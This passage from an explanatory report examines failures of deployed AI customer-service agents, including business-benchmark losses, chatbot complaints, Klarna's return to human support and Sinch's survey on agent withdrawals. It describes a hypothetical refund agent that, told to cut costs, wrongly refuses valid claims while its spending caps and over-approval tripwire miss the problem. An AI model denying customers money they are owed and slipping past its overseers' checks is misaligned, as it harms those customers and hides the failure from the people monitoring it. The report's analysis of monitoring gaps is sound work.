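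Andon Labs has also tried many smaller businesses through its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models devise and run real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Together, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. The largest single loss was $503. Some may yet find customers, but so far the businesses' small scale has done more to limit Andon Labs' losses than the agents' business judgment has.

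### Customers who are wrongly refused

Most of the failures above cost the company money, which gave someone a reason to investigate, but wrongly refusing a refund makes the company's accounts look better. A customer can go to a tribunal, as Jake Moffatt did, but few people will do that for a $40 refund.

Before companies widely used agents that could take actions, the US consumer finance regulator reviewed complaints about banks' chatbots (CFPB, 2023). It found that the chatbots became less effective as customers' problems grew more complex, and that some customers suffered significant harm. Customers also complained of circular answers that sent them back to FAQ pages. Many of these chatbots followed simple scripts, so the complaints don't measure how well current agents perform.

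Qualtrics, which sells software for managing customer experience, reported in *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. A customer who saw no benefit may still have received the right answer, and the figure doesn't measure how many people lost money they were owed.

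An agent may grant refunds because of reviews or refuse them because of its company's goals. Klarna, a payments company, relied heavily on AI for customer service. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in Fortune (2025) that the company had focused too much on cost, which lowered quality, and would invest in human support.

Suppose the invented shop tells its agent to reduce costs, and the agent starts refusing five valid claims an hour. The shop then keeps $4,800 a day that it owes 120 customers. The spending caps don't prevent this because spending has fallen, and Brandt's tripwire is triggered only by too many approvals.

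Reading 50 of the agent's refunds wouldn't reveal the problem either, because every refund it still pays is correct, so Brandt would have to read refusals. The agent now refuses 30 claims an hour, five of them wrongly, so a sample of 50 refusals would contain about eight mistakes. She should also add an alarm for unusually few approvals and give refused customers an easy way to reach a person. If staff reverse many of the refusals customers bring to them, the agent is probably too strict.

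### Companies that withdrew their agents

In May 2026, Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, surveyed 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries. Stacker reports that 74 percent of companies that had deployed AI agents in customer communications had shut one down or rolled it back, often after customers had experienced the failure. MarTech's *Bad AI customer agent bots are a growing brand risk* attributes the withdrawals to governance failures.

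Among the companies with the most mature controls, the figure was 81 percent. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which finds more failures. This is plausible, since a company that never reads its agent's conversations is less likely to notice a reason to withdraw it. The drifting refund agent could have run for a long time at such a company.

But companies with mature controls may have more agents, which could also explain the numbers. If every agent has a 20 percent chance of being withdrawn, a company with six agents has a 74 percent chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with eight has an 83 percent chance. That gap is about as large as Sinch's, and it would appear even if both companies monitored their agents equally well.

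The failures may also have led to the controls, the reverse of what Sinch suggests. A company whose agent embarrassed it in January might have bought better controls by May. Banks and insurers may have both stricter controls and less tolerance for mistakes than other firms. Or the controls may have blocked so much legitimate work that companies gave up on the agents, as ToolGuard's results in the airline tests suggest could happen. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

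Sinch also has a commercial interest in the answer, because companies that blame their systems for failed agents may buy new systems. That is a reason to look for evidence from companies' own incident records, though it doesn't make the figures false.

The 74 percent also counts companies rather than agents, so it isn't a failure rate for agents. A company with 50 agents counts the same whether it withdrew one or all of them, and "rolled back" can mean anything from restoring last week's version to abandoning a project. Suppose Brandt suspended the refund agent after 20 bad refunds, repaired it and restarted it the next day. The shop would have lost about $800 and could truthfully report a rollback, even though its controls had worked.

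A more useful survey would record how many agents each company ran and for how long, when it introduced each control, and how much money and how many customers each failure affected before someone stopped the agent. Sinch's explanation would gain support if companies with better controls withdrew agents more often but lost less each time. If they lost just as much, their monitoring would have raised more alarms without protecting them much.
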